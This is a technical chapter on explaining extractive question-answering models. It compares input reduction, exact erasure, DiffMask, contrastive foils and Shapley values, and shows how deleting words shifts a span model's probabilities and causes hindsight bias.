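If reading models neglected their questions, deleting the question would lower their scores only slightly. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, tested this with a large BERT model on ten datasets. In one test they kept only the interrogatives, such as "who" or "how", and in another they removed every word of the question. The table shows F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the other datasets.

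| Dataset | Full question | Interrogatives only | No question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, version 1.1 | 91.5 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| MCTest (multiple choice) | 87.8 | 64.1 | 61.6 |
| SWAG (multiple choice) | 85.4 | 77.1 | 76.9 |

The model plainly uses the question on SQuAD, but it hardly needs one on SWAG, where the task is to pick the most likely continuation of a description. When only the interrogatives remain, its score on RACE, a multiple-choice dataset drawn from examinations, also drops fairly little, from 68.8 to 56.7, where chance is 25.

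The reason need not be a fault in the model. A RACE question may be as vague as "What can we learn about Chris Ulmer?", while the four answer options contain the specific claims, and the model can check each of them against the passage. The explanation for SWAG is more worrying. Its answer options came from a language model trained on a collection of books that was also used to train BERT. Because of this overlap, Sugawara and colleagues suspect severe data leakage, meaning that BERT's training data included material related to the test. A heat map that gives the question low scores could therefore be accurate on these datasets, and a low score on SQuAD needs a different explanation from a low score on SWAG.

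The SQuAD figures seem to contradict the results of input reduction, which leaves about two words per question without losing accuracy. The results differ because Sugawara and colleagues apply one rule to every question, whereas input reduction searches each question separately for a fragment that happens to preserve the answer. Finding such a fragment is much weaker evidence that the model ignores the other words than good performance under a fixed rule would be.

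In *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) repeated the reductions with BERT and XLNet, another pretrained network, on SQuAD and five other datasets. The reduced questions averaged about one to three words on every dataset. On SQuAD, the reductions with BERT cut the average question from 11.54 words to 2.32.

They report that the most common reduced SQuAD question is an empty string, at 40%, which is hard to reconcile with other results. If a model with an F1 of 88 gave the same answers to 40% of the questions after all their words were removed, its F1 without questions would be at least about 28. But Sugawara and colleagues measured 12.0, and a later test of a smaller BERT model gave 10.2. Until someone explains the gap, the 40% figure is poor evidence that models ignore the question.

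### Confidence on questions nobody would ask

Feng and colleagues attribute this behaviour to overconfidence. Training rewards the model for being confident in the right answer to real questions, but doesn't penalise equal confidence when the question is reduced to "did". Such a fragment is another out-of-distribution input, and the model was never trained to lower its confidence on those.

They checked whether too much training was to blame, since networks tend to become more overconfident late in training. Input reduction gave similar results on versions of the Document Reader saved after every pass through the data, so stopping earlier would not have helped. They also argue against the standard repair, which rescales a finished model's probabilities to match its accuracy, because one adjustment for all inputs cannot single out the fragments.

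Longpre and colleagues doubt that overconfidence explains the short fragments. Other researchers had found that pretrained models judge their own uncertainty better than older networks, including on unfamiliar text, yet the pretrained BERT and XLNet produced fragments as short as the Document Reader's. This doesn't rule out overconfidence, because a model can be well calibrated on real sentences from a new source and still be overconfident about a two-word question. BERT was more confident on the reduced SQuAD question than on the original in 85% of cases.

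However, that figure partly reflects how the search works. At each step, Longpre and colleagues delete the word whose removal leaves the model's confidence highest, so the search favors fragments on which the model is confident. Random fragments of the same length would be a fairer test of how the model handles incomplete questions in general.

Longpre and colleagues' better evidence is that the fragments are far from arbitrary. Models trained from different random starts reduced the same questions to similar fragments, with an average word overlap of 57.1%, against 13.8% for random fragments. Models also did better on fragments made by a model trained on a different dataset than on random ones, closing an average of 46.6% of the F1 gap between random fragments and full questions. People gave the exact answer to 32% of BERT's fragments, compared with 17% of the random ones. Longpre and colleagues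 suggest that the fragments contain signals that help answer questions but that people mostly cannot read. These results limit how much Hase and colleagues' point about random starts can explain, although models with similar designs could share the same odd responses.

Training data can change how a model responds to a missing question. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that the passage does not answer, and a model may reply that there is no answer. When Sugawara and colleagues deleted the questions from this dataset, their model gave that reply every time. The original SQuAD has no such option, so a model trained on it must choose a span of the passage whatever the question looks like.

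### When one deletion rearranges the heat map

Feng and colleagues attribute their results to both overconfidence and an unstable importance ranking. In one SQuAD example, the question is "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" After the procedure deletes the word ranked least important, "advertisement" has the highest leave-one-out score in the question. After it deletes the next word ranked least important, "advertisement" has the lowest score, so the procedure deletes it too.

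A little algebra shows what such a jump requires. Write $g_j(x)$ for the leave-one-out score of word $j$, and suppose that removing word $i$ barely changes the output, so that $f(y\mid x)\approx f(y\mid x_{-i})$. Then

$$g_j(x)-g_j(x_{-i})\approx f(y\mid x_{-i,-j})-f(y\mid x_{-j})$$

The left side is how much word $j$'s score falls when word $i$ is removed. The right side is the effect of removing word $i$ when word $j$ is already missing. Removing a word from the full question can therefore be harmless, even if removing it matters a great deal once another word is gone.

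If two words are interchangeable clues, removing one should raise the score of the other, because the model now depends on it. If the score of "advertisement" itself fell, rather than the scores of other words rising past it, then deleting "advertisement" lowered the model's confidence and deleting a second word as well restored it. Losing information would not ordinarily restore confidence, so this looks more like an erratic response to broken questions.

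A gradient describes how the output changes near the current input. It doesn't show how the gradient itself will change after the next deletion, which Feng and colleagues call second-order sensitivity. A heat map doesn't show such interactions between words because it relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption.

### Training the model to be unsure

Feng and colleagues' remedy is to teach the model not to commit itself on fragments. They ran input reduction on the training set, collected the shortest versions $\tilde x$ of each question, and trained the model further to maximise

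$$\sum_{(x,y)}\log f(y\mid x)+\lambda\sum_{\tilde x}H\bigl(f(\cdot\mid\tilde x)\bigr)$$

The first sum rewards correct answers to full questions. In the second, $H$ is entropy, which is highest when the model gives every possible answer the same probability. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two sums.

| Document Reader on SQuAD | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on full questions | 77.41 | 78.03 |
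| Mean words in reduced questions | 2.27 | 4.97 |
| Human F1 on reduced questions | 31.72 | 51.61 |

After this training, the Tesla question shrinks to "spend Astor money on?" instead of "did", with a confidence of 0.52. Longer reduced questions are not very surprising, since the training penalised confidence on the short ones. The human scores are more informative, because the training used no human judgements. When Feng and colleagues repeated the training with randomly shortened questions, the reduced questions did not get longer, so the shortened questions used for training have to come from the search.

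If models were confident on fragments because they read shallowly, training them to be less confident on fragments should help them with questions from other sources. Longpre and colleagues tested a simplified version of this training with BERT on 12 other datasets, and F1 fell by 2.7 points on average. In *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) extended the test to four kinds of damage: deleting the question, deleting function words from question and passage, shuffling words, and shuffling sentences. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on SQuAD to be unsure about inputs with one kind of damage or all four kinds.

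Neither model improved on other datasets or on passages with misleading sentences added, and some results got much worse. When RoBERTa was trained on all four kinds of damage, its F1 stayed at about 91 on SQuAD but fell from 61.8 to 25.3 on Natural Questions, a dataset of questions people typed into a search engine.

Shinoda and colleagues also found that the training often taught a model to recognise only the kind of damage it had seen. On SQuAD, BERT's entropy, out of a maximum of 11.9, was 7.03 when the question was missing and 3.43 when only the function words were missing. Training it to be uncertain when the question was missing raised its entropy in that case to the maximum, but its entropy without function words rose only to 3.69. Training on some kinds of damage did carry over to others, such as from function-word deletion to word shuffling. The remedy may therefore make reduced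 questions more readable mainly by teaching the model to recognise fragments, without changing how it reads full questions. If so, the explanations have become more plausible, but nobody has shown that they are more faithful.

### Shortened prompts in current models

Experiments with recent language models show the same contrast between searching for removable words and applying a fixed rule, though they don't repeat input reduction on a question with an intact passage. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) searched for text that could be removed from prompts containing worked examples while keeping the content of the output the same. It removed 65.3% of the characters on average, and more from prompts for 70-billion-parameter models than from prompts for small ones.

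*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) used fixed rules to strip whole classes of words from the user's message, including the passage if there was one. On the yes/no questions of BoolQ, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 82.6% with the full text, 77.0% without words such as articles and prepositions, 38.7% with only nouns, verbs and numbers, and 5.5% with only nouns and numbers. Guessing would score about 50%, so a score of 5.5% means that in most cases the model cannot have given a usable yes or no. The limit on response length also shrank, which may account for part of the fall. Still, this behavior is quite unlike that of the Document Reader, which had to pick a span however little of the question was left.

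In current models, deleting a word that seems irrelevant can also change the output, which is the reverse of the Broncos case. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, deleted each word of a prompt in turn and measured the change in the average log-probability of the original response, using four models from the Qwen-3.5 and Gemma-3 families. They then asked the same model whether the response depended on the word. For 9.1% to 68.0% of the words with a substantial effect, the model answered that it did not, with the rate varying by model and dataset.

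The denials can be correct, because the models had to say whether the response's claim or numbers would change, and a deletion can alter the probability of the wording without altering either. In a follow-up experiment, Jiang and colleagues kept every word in place to avoid the position shifts that deletion causes. They set the stored vectors of the most influential "irrelevant" word to zero and had the model answer again. Accuracy rose by up to 8.9 points on a mathematics benchmark, so at least some of these words were making the answers worse.

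## Why does erasure often leave only the answer?

Unlike input reduction, a search that may also remove passage words can shrink an example to the answer and nothing else. De Cao and colleagues searched the Broncos example for the smallest part of the question and passage that keeps a BERT model's prediction. The search essentially kept "Stanford University" and dropped everything else, including the question. (An exact search is affordable here despite the 275 billion subsets. If two words are enough, a search that tries the smallest sets first has at most 741 sets to check.)

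If we treat this result as an explanation, it implies that the model found the practice ground without using the question. That is hard to believe, since Sugawara and colleagues found that BERT does very badly on SQuAD when the questions are missing. The result comes partly from how span-selecting models compute probabilities and partly from searching with the answer already known.

### Fewer words, fewer rivals

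A span-selecting model divides its probability among the positions in the passage. Deleting a word therefore removes a possible answer as well as a piece of evidence.

A constructed example shows how much this matters. Suppose an answer could start at any of 200 positions. The right one has a logit of 5 (the logit is the number $a\cdot h_i$ in BERT's formula), and the other 199 have logits of 0. The probability of the right start is

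$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+199}\approx 0.43$$

Now delete 190 of the other words and hold the remaining logits fixed. The probability becomes

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+9}\approx 0.94$$

The model looks far more confident, although the support for the answer hasn't changed. In a real network the logits would change too, because each position's vector depends on the other words. Holding the logits fixed isolates the effect of having fewer candidates.

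This effect barely changes leave-one-out scores. Deleting one of the 199 rivals raises the probability by about 0.001, so each gets a score just below zero. The distortion grows when a method deletes many words at once, as searches for a minimal set do.

Deleting a word of the answer reduces the span's probability to zero, so each answer word gets the largest possible score. An untrained network would give the same result, which is a reason for caution about tests that use the answer span as the ground truth for a good explanation.

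A search for the smallest sufficient input cannot delete the answer, and deleting other candidate answers helps preserve the model's prediction. Once only "Stanford University" remains, the model can choose only "Stanford", "University" or the full phrase. If the answer is a single word, the model has only one choice. Any span-selecting model would then return the original answer or part of it, so the minimal set reveals almost nothing about the model being explained.

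### Placeholders and the option not to answer

A model can still select a placeholder, so masking keeps the other candidate answers available, but their logits may change. The table continues the constructed example, with the answer's logit still at 5.

| What happens to the 190 other words | Logits competing with the answer | Probability of the answer's start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 199 at 0 | 0.43 |
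| Deletion | 9 at 0 | 0.94 |
| Masking, with no effect on logits | 199 at 0 | 0.43 |
| Masking, which lowers their logits | 9 at 0, 190 at −5 | 0.94 |
| Masking, which raises their logits | 9 at 0, 190 at 1 | 0.22 |
| Deletion, with a "no answer" option | 9 at 0, "no answer" at 6 | 0.26 |

If the model gives placeholders almost no probability of being the answer, masking inflates the answer's probability almost as much as deletion does. An analyst can check for this by comparing the total probability of the masked positions before and after masking.

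Masking also makes the scores of the answer words informative. Given "The Broncos practiced at ▢ ▢ and stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott", a model might still select the two placeholders, because the surrounding words show where the answer is. A small fall in probability could therefore mean that the model can locate the answer from its surroundings, or that it is relying on position alone. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, trained BERT on a version of SQuAD with a heavily skewed distribution of answer positions. Its performance was only 37.48%, and a correction for the skew raised it to 81.64%. A model that relies on position in this way could keep selecting a masked answer without using the words around it.

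Sugawara and colleagues replaced every content word in the passage with an unknown-word token and left the question unchanged. BERT then rarely found the answer, and its F1 on SQuAD fell from 91.5 to 17.4. The replacement preserved the answers' positions but must have hidden most answers, since De Cao and colleagues found that nouns and proper nouns make up 84% of SQuAD answers.

If a model can decline to answer, its "no answer" option remains however many words are deleted. In the last row of the table, this option has a logit of 6, perhaps because the model has learned to decline when the evidence is missing. That is higher than the answer's logit, so "no answer" wins even though only nine other positions are left. Sugawara and colleagues repeated the replacement of content words on SQuAD 2.0, which allows this reply. The score on answerable questions fell from 82.6 to 0.4, while the score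 on unanswerable ones rose from 79.9 to 99.6, so the model was declining almost every time. Their test hid most of the answers along with the evidence, so it doesn't show whether such a model would also decline when given "Stanford University" alone. That would require a test that keeps the answer visible and removes the rest.

### Hindsight bias

Even if the number of candidates never changed, a minimal set could still be misleading. De Cao and colleagues point out that a model may have used a word even if removing it doesn't change the output. They use the term "hindsight bias" for the error of concluding that the model ignored such a word. The search starts with the model's output and can test any reduced input against it, whereas the model had to determine from the full text which words mattered.

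The bias appears even in a task with only two possible outputs, where removing input cannot remove an answer. A small network receives a sequence of up to ten digits and a query of two digits, such as 8 and 1, and decides whether the sequence contains more 8s than 1s. It is right more than 99% of the time. For a sequence such as 8 3 1 8 5 8 1, exact erasure keeps a single 8, because one 8 and no 1s also gives "more 8s". But the network could not be right so often without taking all the 8s and 1s into account.

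Leave-one-out can fail here too. If there are four 8s and two 1s, removing any one digit doesn't change the decision, though it may shift the probability a little.

The network was small enough for De Cao and colleagues to check how it worked. Its first layer turns each digit into two numbers, and a plot of these numbers showed the digits in the query cleanly separated from the rest. They concluded that this layer picks out the relevant digits and that the next layer, which reads the sequence in order, counts them. A correct explanation at that point should give equal weight to every 8 and every 1 and none to the other digits. They measured how far each method's scores were from this pattern, where 0 is a perfect match and the maximum is about 0.69. Exact erasure scored 0.27, and their own method, DiffMask, scored 0.00. This standard of correctness depends on their reading of the plot, but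 that reading is hard to dispute for such a simple network.

Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) ran a similar test on graphs in a companion paper, *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*. They gave a network a set of coloured edges and asked whether one colour was more common than another. They then measured each explanation's precision (the share of its kept edges that are in either of the two colours) and recall (the share of all edges in those colours that it keeps).

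| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exact erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 |
| Learned masks, fitted to each example | 96.7 | 26.2 |
| Learned masks, trained across examples | 98.8 | 100.0 |

Erasure kept only relevant words, but it missed five-sixths of what it should have kept. An analyst could therefore rely on a minimal set more to identify relevant words than to rule out others. In extractive question answering, even the included words are uninformative if they are just the answer.

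Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, did well on the graphs without any search. On the digits it scored 0.27, no better than exact erasure. Exact erasure showed hindsight bias in both tasks, but the tests give no stable ranking of the other methods.

### How DiffMask works

De Cao and colleagues proposed DiffMask (Differentiable Masking) as an alternative to searching each example for removable words. It trains small classifiers to predict those words from the hidden layers of the model under study, without changing the model itself.

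The model first processes the full question and passage, and DiffMask saves the vectors from every layer. At each layer, a classifier takes a word's vector from that layer, along with its original input vector, and votes on whether to keep the word. Write $v_i^{(k)}$ for the vote of layer $k$ on word $i$, where zero means "mask". The decision at layer $\ell$ is the product of the votes so far:

$$z_i=\prod_{k=0}^{\ell}v_i^{(k)}$$

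One vote to mask is therefore enough, and later layers cannot bring the word back.

DiffMask then goes back to the input and replaces the masked words with a baseline vector $u$:

$$\hat x_i=z_i\,x_i+(1-z_i)\,u$$

DiffMask learns a single vector $u$ during training and replaces every masked word with it. De Cao and colleagues don't use a zero vector because it may carry information for the model. The model runs again on the altered input $\hat x$, and DiffMask compares the new output with the original.

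Training looks for classifiers and a baseline vector that keep as few words as possible without changing the output too much:

$$\min\sum_{x}\#\{i:z_i\neq 0\}\quad\text{such that}\quad D\bigl[f(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,f(\cdot\mid\hat x)\bigr]\le m\ \text{ for every } x$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the second distribution differs from the first. The limit $m$ is 1 for SQuAD. Training enforces the limit through a penalty whose weight grows while $D$ exceeds $m$.

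Gradients cannot train a plain keep-or-mask decision, because a small change in a classifier usually leaves the decision the same. DiffMask therefore draws each vote at random from a distribution that can produce exact zeros as well as values between 0 and 1. Only an exact zero hides a word completely, so the word's final score is the probability that its gate is nonzero.

The limit on the divergence is fairly loose. If the model is almost certain of one start position, a divergence of 1 allows that position's probability to fall to $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. But the limit applies to the whole distribution, so lowering the probabilities of other positions also counts toward it. In the constructed example, masking 190 words and lowering their logits to −5 raised the answer's start probability from 0.43 to 0.94. The divergence from the original distribution is about 1.95, which is over the limit.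 The limit does little to preserve the other positions when the model is already nearly certain, because they then have almost no probability to lose.

### Why train on many examples?

The main defence against hindsight bias is that DiffMask learns one set of classifiers for the whole dataset, here 86,706 SQuAD training examples, and then applies them to new examples. De Cao and colleagues call this amortisation. A classifier at the input layer receives only the vector of a single word, before the network has combined it with the question. It has no information about whether "Marriott" belongs to the answer or to a rival, so it must treat the word the same way whether the question is about a hotel or a practice ground. A higher layer's vector may contain the information needed to drop the word.

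Masks fitted to a single example have no such restriction. When De Cao and colleagues fitted DiffMask to the Broncos example alone, with the same objective, the result resembled that of exact erasure. In their sentiment experiments, they masked hidden vectors instead of input words, again fitting to one example at a time. Every vector in every layer was masked, because the method had learned a baseline vector specific to that example. Such a baseline can reproduce the output by itself, which leaves the heat map blank. Sharing the baseline across examples prevents it from storing the answer to each one.

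*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) warns that amortised explanation methods can learn to encode the prediction in their choice of inputs. For a reading model, a classifier in a high layer might recognise the answer and keep only those words, which would bring back the original problem. DiffMask's use of the model's own layers doesn't rule this out, because the upper layers may already encode the answer. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) notes that explainers trained to produce scores in a single pass can also be inaccurate, and proposes detecting the poor explanations and improving them with extra computation. DiffMask's input scores had a standard deviation of only 0.05 across five runs on sentiment, but such stability, though helpful, doesn't exclude these errors.

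### What DiffMask found on SQuAD

De Cao and colleagues applied DiffMask to a 24-layer BERT-large model. On the Broncos example, where exact search kept two words, DiffMask averaged over the layers keeps many more: the question words, "practice" and "practiced" in the two sentences, and the names of all the places that could be answers. The classifiers drop "Santa Clara Marriott" only at layers 13 to 16, and in the end the question and the answer matter most.

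Across the validation set, the classifiers kept words from the question through more layers than words from the passage. On average, they dropped conjunctions at the input layer and prepositions at the first layer, but kept proper nouns until after the 14th. Punctuation lasted longest, usually beyond the 17th layer, perhaps because it marks where sentences end. De Cao and colleagues suggest that BERT can do without words like prepositions because its pretraining taught it to fill in missing text. If so, a low score may mean that the model can reconstruct the word, an ambiguity that also affects masks and sampled replacements.

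In the higher layers, DiffMask masked more than 95% of the words while the model kept its original prediction in over 90% of cases. When the model answered incorrectly, DiffMask still kept the words of the annotated answer about 60% of the time. De Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was still considering the right answer. It would be stronger evidence if compared with the rate for other plausible wrong answers, since the Broncos example shows that DiffMask can keep several candidates for many layers.

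Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, also found that rivals receive high scores, using integrated gradients on a smaller BERT model. For "how many" and "how much" questions on SQuAD, 5.6% of the numbers in a passage were among the five top-scoring words at the first layer, and 15.5% at the last. They found this puzzling because the model still gave the exact answer to 87.35% of these questions. But rivals affect the answer's probability by competing with it. If $s_k$ is the logit of another start position $k$, then

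$$\frac{\partial \log P_{start}(i)}{\partial s_k}=-P_{start}(k)$$

A strong competing answer can therefore have a large gradient even if the model doesn't choose it. Ramnath and colleagues score each word by the length of a vector. This discards the sign, so a word that lowers the answer's probability can rank as high as one that raises it.

In the same study, the answer's own words made up 27% of the top five at the first layer and 35% at the last. The passages have 100 to 300 words, so this is far more than the answer's share of the text, but far less than the near-total focus on the answer in exact search.

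De Cao and colleagues compared DiffMask with other methods on SQuAD only qualitatively, using a few examples. On the Broncos example, two methods that optimise scores for each input separately put most weight on the answer and on words that show the type of question. Integrated gradients showed no clear pattern, which they attribute to its zero baseline. Unlike in the digit task, they had no correct explanation to compare against. A heat map that includes the question and the verb is more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. DiffMask's scores later predicted only weakly how models answer altered passages.

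De Cao and colleagues write that the model takes 13 to 16 layers to "realize" that "Santa Clara Marriott" is irrelevant, but their result shows only that a classifier can predict from the vectors at those layers that the name is safe to mask. The model itself may not use that information. It may also have used the name in earlier layers, for example to compare the two places where the Broncos went. Masking the name in the input and rerunning the model cannot show whether it did.

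### Choosing the output to explain

Some of the trouble with answer spans comes from choices an analyst makes before running any method. Each choice changes what a high score for a word means.

| Choice | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Track the predicted answer | The word supports the span that the model selected |
| Track the annotated answer | The word supports the correct span, whether or not the model selected it |
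| Score start and end together | The word supports the exact span |
| Score start and end separately | The word supports one boundary of the span |
| Allow removal of answer words | The word is evidence, or part of the answer, or both |
| Protect answer words | The word is outside the answer and supports it, or weakens its rivals |
| Contrast the answer with a rival | The word favours the answer over that particular rival |

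An analyst can also record whichever answer the model selects after each removal, rather than track one particular answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses such records to train an explainer to predict whether removing part of a language model's input changes its answer, and what the new answer is. These records show which answer replaces the original, but they miss removals that weaken the original answer without replacing it. Tracking a fixed output shows those removals. Researchers also do this for written responses, although a language model can still write the same response after text is removed from its input.

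Scoring the start and end together usually means multiplying their probabilities. Shinoda and colleagues make the underlying assumption explicit: given the question and passage, the model treats the two positions as independent. With log-probabilities, the joint score of a word is then exactly the sum of its start score and its end score:

$$\log\frac{P(i,j\mid x)}{P(i,j\mid x_{-w})}=\log\frac{P_{start}(i\mid x)}{P_{start}(i\mid x_{-w})}+\log\frac{P_{end}(j\mid x)}{P_{end}(j\mid x_{-w})}$$

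A combined score for the answer's start and end can hide which of the two a removed word affects. Suppose that removing the "and" after "University" leaves the start probability at 0.90 but lowers the end probability from 0.89 to 0.40, because it is now less clear where the name stops. (The figures after removal are invented.) The joint probability falls from 0.80 to 0.36, so "and" looks like important evidence about where the Broncos practised. Separate scores would show that it affects only where the answer ends.

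Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, scored the start and end of the answer separately for BERT on 950 SQuAD questions. They compared three gradient-based methods by masking the half of the tokens that scored highest. Comprehensiveness ranged from 0.724 to 0.742 for the start and from 0.735 to 0.751 for the end, and the methods ranked the same for both. These averages do not show whether the start and end depend on the same words. They also exempted only the markers between question and passage from masking, so the masked half could include the answer, which may account for part of the high comprehensiveness.

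Protecting the answer words does not solve the problem for a search that deletes text. If only the answer is protected, the smallest sufficient set of other words is usually empty, because no rival answers remain. The search needs to keep the rivals too. In the Broncos passage, protecting the four place names leaves 27 words of the question and passage to search and excludes 11. The result would then have to include whatever the model needs to distinguish the four places. The analyst has to decide in advance which spans count as rivals, and could leave out one that the model scores highly.

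Protecting the answer can also reveal it. Shinoda and colleagues kept each answer intact when they shuffled the words of SQuAD sentences, so the answer could be the only phrase left in its normal order. Sugawara and colleagues reduced this risk by cutting the text into pieces as long as the answer and shuffling the pieces, which leaves many other phrases of the same length intact. Neither study compared explanations with and without protecting the answer.

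### Why this answer and not another?

Contrasting the answer with one rival removes the effect of the other candidates altogether. For two start positions $i$ and $r$,

$$\log\frac{P_{start}(i)}{P_{start}(r)}=s_i-s_r$$

because the denominators cancel. In the constructed example, this difference is 5 with 199 rivals and still 5 with nine, as long as the chosen rival remains in the passage. A change in the difference must therefore come from a change in the two logits.

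The idea draws on research into how people explain things. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) argues that people usually answer "why P, rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is an alternative called the foil. A good explanation can leave out whatever P and Q share. For instance, the reasons a company hired one person rather than another differ from the reasons it hired anyone.

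The choice of foil would also matter in the Broncos passage. If the foil is "San Jose State", where the Panthers practised, the team's name should favour the right answer, and the verb should matter less because both places are practice grounds. If the foil is "Santa Clara Marriott", the verb distinguishes the two places, since the Broncos went to both. A single heat map for "Stanford University" mixes these comparisons. A separate contrastive map for each foil would show whether the model uses the name for the first and the verb for the second, as a careful reader would.

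*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that choosing the foil is not simple in classification. It is harder in span selection, because a passage of 29 words contains 435 possible spans. The span with the second-highest probability may well be "Stanford" or "at Stanford University", and contrasting the answer with either explains only where the span begins or ends. A non-overlapping span of the same type, such as another place, is usually a more informative foil.

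Contrast does not eliminate hindsight bias, however. A search could keep both places and still find a few words, such as "practiced" next to one of them, that preserve the model's preference, even if the model used much more of the passage.

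## How does the rest of the passage change which parts look important?

A sentence's removal score depends on both the sentence and the text that remains without it, so changing the remaining text can change the score even when the sentence and the model stay the same.

Suppose a model has to choose from a list of places where the Broncos might have practised. The list comes with the question, so removing a sentence from the passage cannot remove the answer. In one version of the passage, sentence A is "The Broncos practiced at Stanford University" and sentence B is "Stanford University hosted the Broncos' practices", so either sentence is enough to answer the question. In another version, A is "The Broncos practiced on the same campus as the visiting college team" and B is "The visiting college team practiced at Stanford University", so the model needs both. The probabilities in the table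 are invented, and the scores are calculated from them.

| | Either sentence is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer with neither sentence | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| With only one of them | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| With both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Leave-one-out score of each sentence | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Gain from adding a sentence when the other is missing | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| Shapley value of each sentence | 0.40 | 0.40 |

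In both versions, the two sentences together raise the probability by 0.80. The leave-one-out scores add up to 0.04 in one version and 1.50 in the other, so adding up sentence scores can underestimate or overestimate a paragraph's importance.

Removing both A and B from the passage and then adding one back reverses the results. A sentence that looked useless now produces a gain of 0.78, and one that looked essential produces a gain of 0.05. Both sets of numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures how much the model loses when a sentence is removed from the full passage, while the gain measures how much a sentence contributes when the other is absent.

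### Shapley values

The Shapley value is a compromise between these two measurements. Write $f(S)$ for the probability of the original answer when only the sentences in $S$ are visible, and $n$ for the number of sentences. The Shapley value of sentence $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

With this fraction, the value is the average rise in probability when sentence $i$ appears, if the sentences are revealed one at a time in a random order. Two sentences have two possible orders, so the value is the average of the gain and the leave-one-out score. This is (0.78 + 0.02)/2 = 0.40 when either sentence is enough, and (0.05 + 0.75)/2 = 0.40 when both are necessary.

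Shapley values always add up to the total change, here 0.80, which makes them attractive for dividing credit. But in this example they hide the difference between the two versions. Someone who sees 0.40 for each sentence cannot tell whether the model would keep its answer without sentence A. The interaction between the sentences does show this:

$$f(\{A,B\})-f(\{A\})-f(\{B\})+f(\varnothing)$$

The interaction between the two sentences is −0.76 when either is enough and 0.70 when both are necessary. A negative interaction means that the sentences overlap, and a positive one means that they contribute more together than separately.

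Calculating exact Shapley values requires the model's output for all $2^n$ subsets of $n$ sentences, so researchers usually sample random orders instead. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, use 50 orders for contexts of about ten sentences, which takes about 500 evaluations. They prove a bound on the sampling error, but for ten sentences, 50 orders and outputs between 0 and 1, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that the errors are below about 0.49. Guaranteeing 0.05 would take about 4,800 orders, or 48,000 evaluations, whereas the exact calculation takes 1,024 evaluations. Real errors are usually much smaller than the worst-case bound, but for ten sentences the exact values are probably worth the extra evaluations.

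Chen, Hou and colleagues report that leave-one-out gives duplicated sentences scores near zero, as in the example, while Shapley values are less affected by duplication. However, their $f$ is a small network trained to rank sentences annotated as evidence above other sentences. Its Shapley values help decide which sentences to keep, but they do not show how a language model uses those sentences.

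The same distinction applies to whole documents. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out that documents retrieved for one query tend to overlap, so treating them as independent is unrealistic. *MaxShapley* (2025) handles overlap by giving each point in an answer the support score of its best source. If two sources support the only point with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, their Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.4. This shares credit reasonably, but a source can support a point that the model took from elsewhere.

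### Sampling new surroundings

An experimenter can also replace the text around a phrase instead of averaging over subsets of the existing text. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) do this in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, with a method called Sampling and Occlusion. They consider phrases such as "not interesting", where removing "interesting" makes the phrase less negative, so ordinary occlusion scores "interesting" as a negative word. To measure how "not" changes the effect of "interesting", they first need a score for "interesting" that does not depend on the "not" beside it.

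A language model trained on the task's training data proposes new neighbours $c_1,\dots,c_K$ for the phrase $p$. For each proposal, the method compares the model's output with the phrase present and with padding tokens in its place:

$$\phi(p)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[s(p,c_k,r)-s(\text{padding},c_k,r)\bigr]$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for the prediction and $r$ is the rest of the input, which stays fixed. Jin and colleagues draw 20 samples of 10 neighbouring words, whereas Kim and colleagues sample replacements for the scored word itself.

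The result measures how much the phrase usually contributes in surroundings like these. If the sampled text replaces sentence B and rarely contains the same evidence, sentence A will score about 0.78 when either sentence is enough and about 0.05 when both are necessary. These scores, which are the gains in the table, are close to the opposite of the leave-one-out scores. They would mislead anyone who wants to know how removing sentence A from this particular passage would affect the model.

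With BERT on film reviews, the method's word scores correlated at 0.63 with the reference scores, against 0.22 for ordinary occlusion. For phrases, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.41. But the reference scores for words were the coefficients of a linear model, which gives a word the same weight in every sentence. This favours a method designed to ignore the surrounding text. The reference scores for phrases were human sentiment ratings, so agreement with them is evidence of plausibility.

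Jin and colleagues tested their sampling method on sentiment analysis and relation extraction, and span selection would be harder. In the Broncos passage, the ten words around "practiced" include "Stanford University", so most samples would replace the answer itself. If the passage repeated the fact further away, that repetition would stay in place and keep the score low. They foresee this problem in long texts and suggest combining their sampling with Shapley values. They also found that sampling more neighbours eventually stopped helping, which fits their view that words rarely interact with distant ones. That may be true in a film review, but a reading comprehension model may have to connect a question with evidence pages away.

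### Removing the evidence or the distractor

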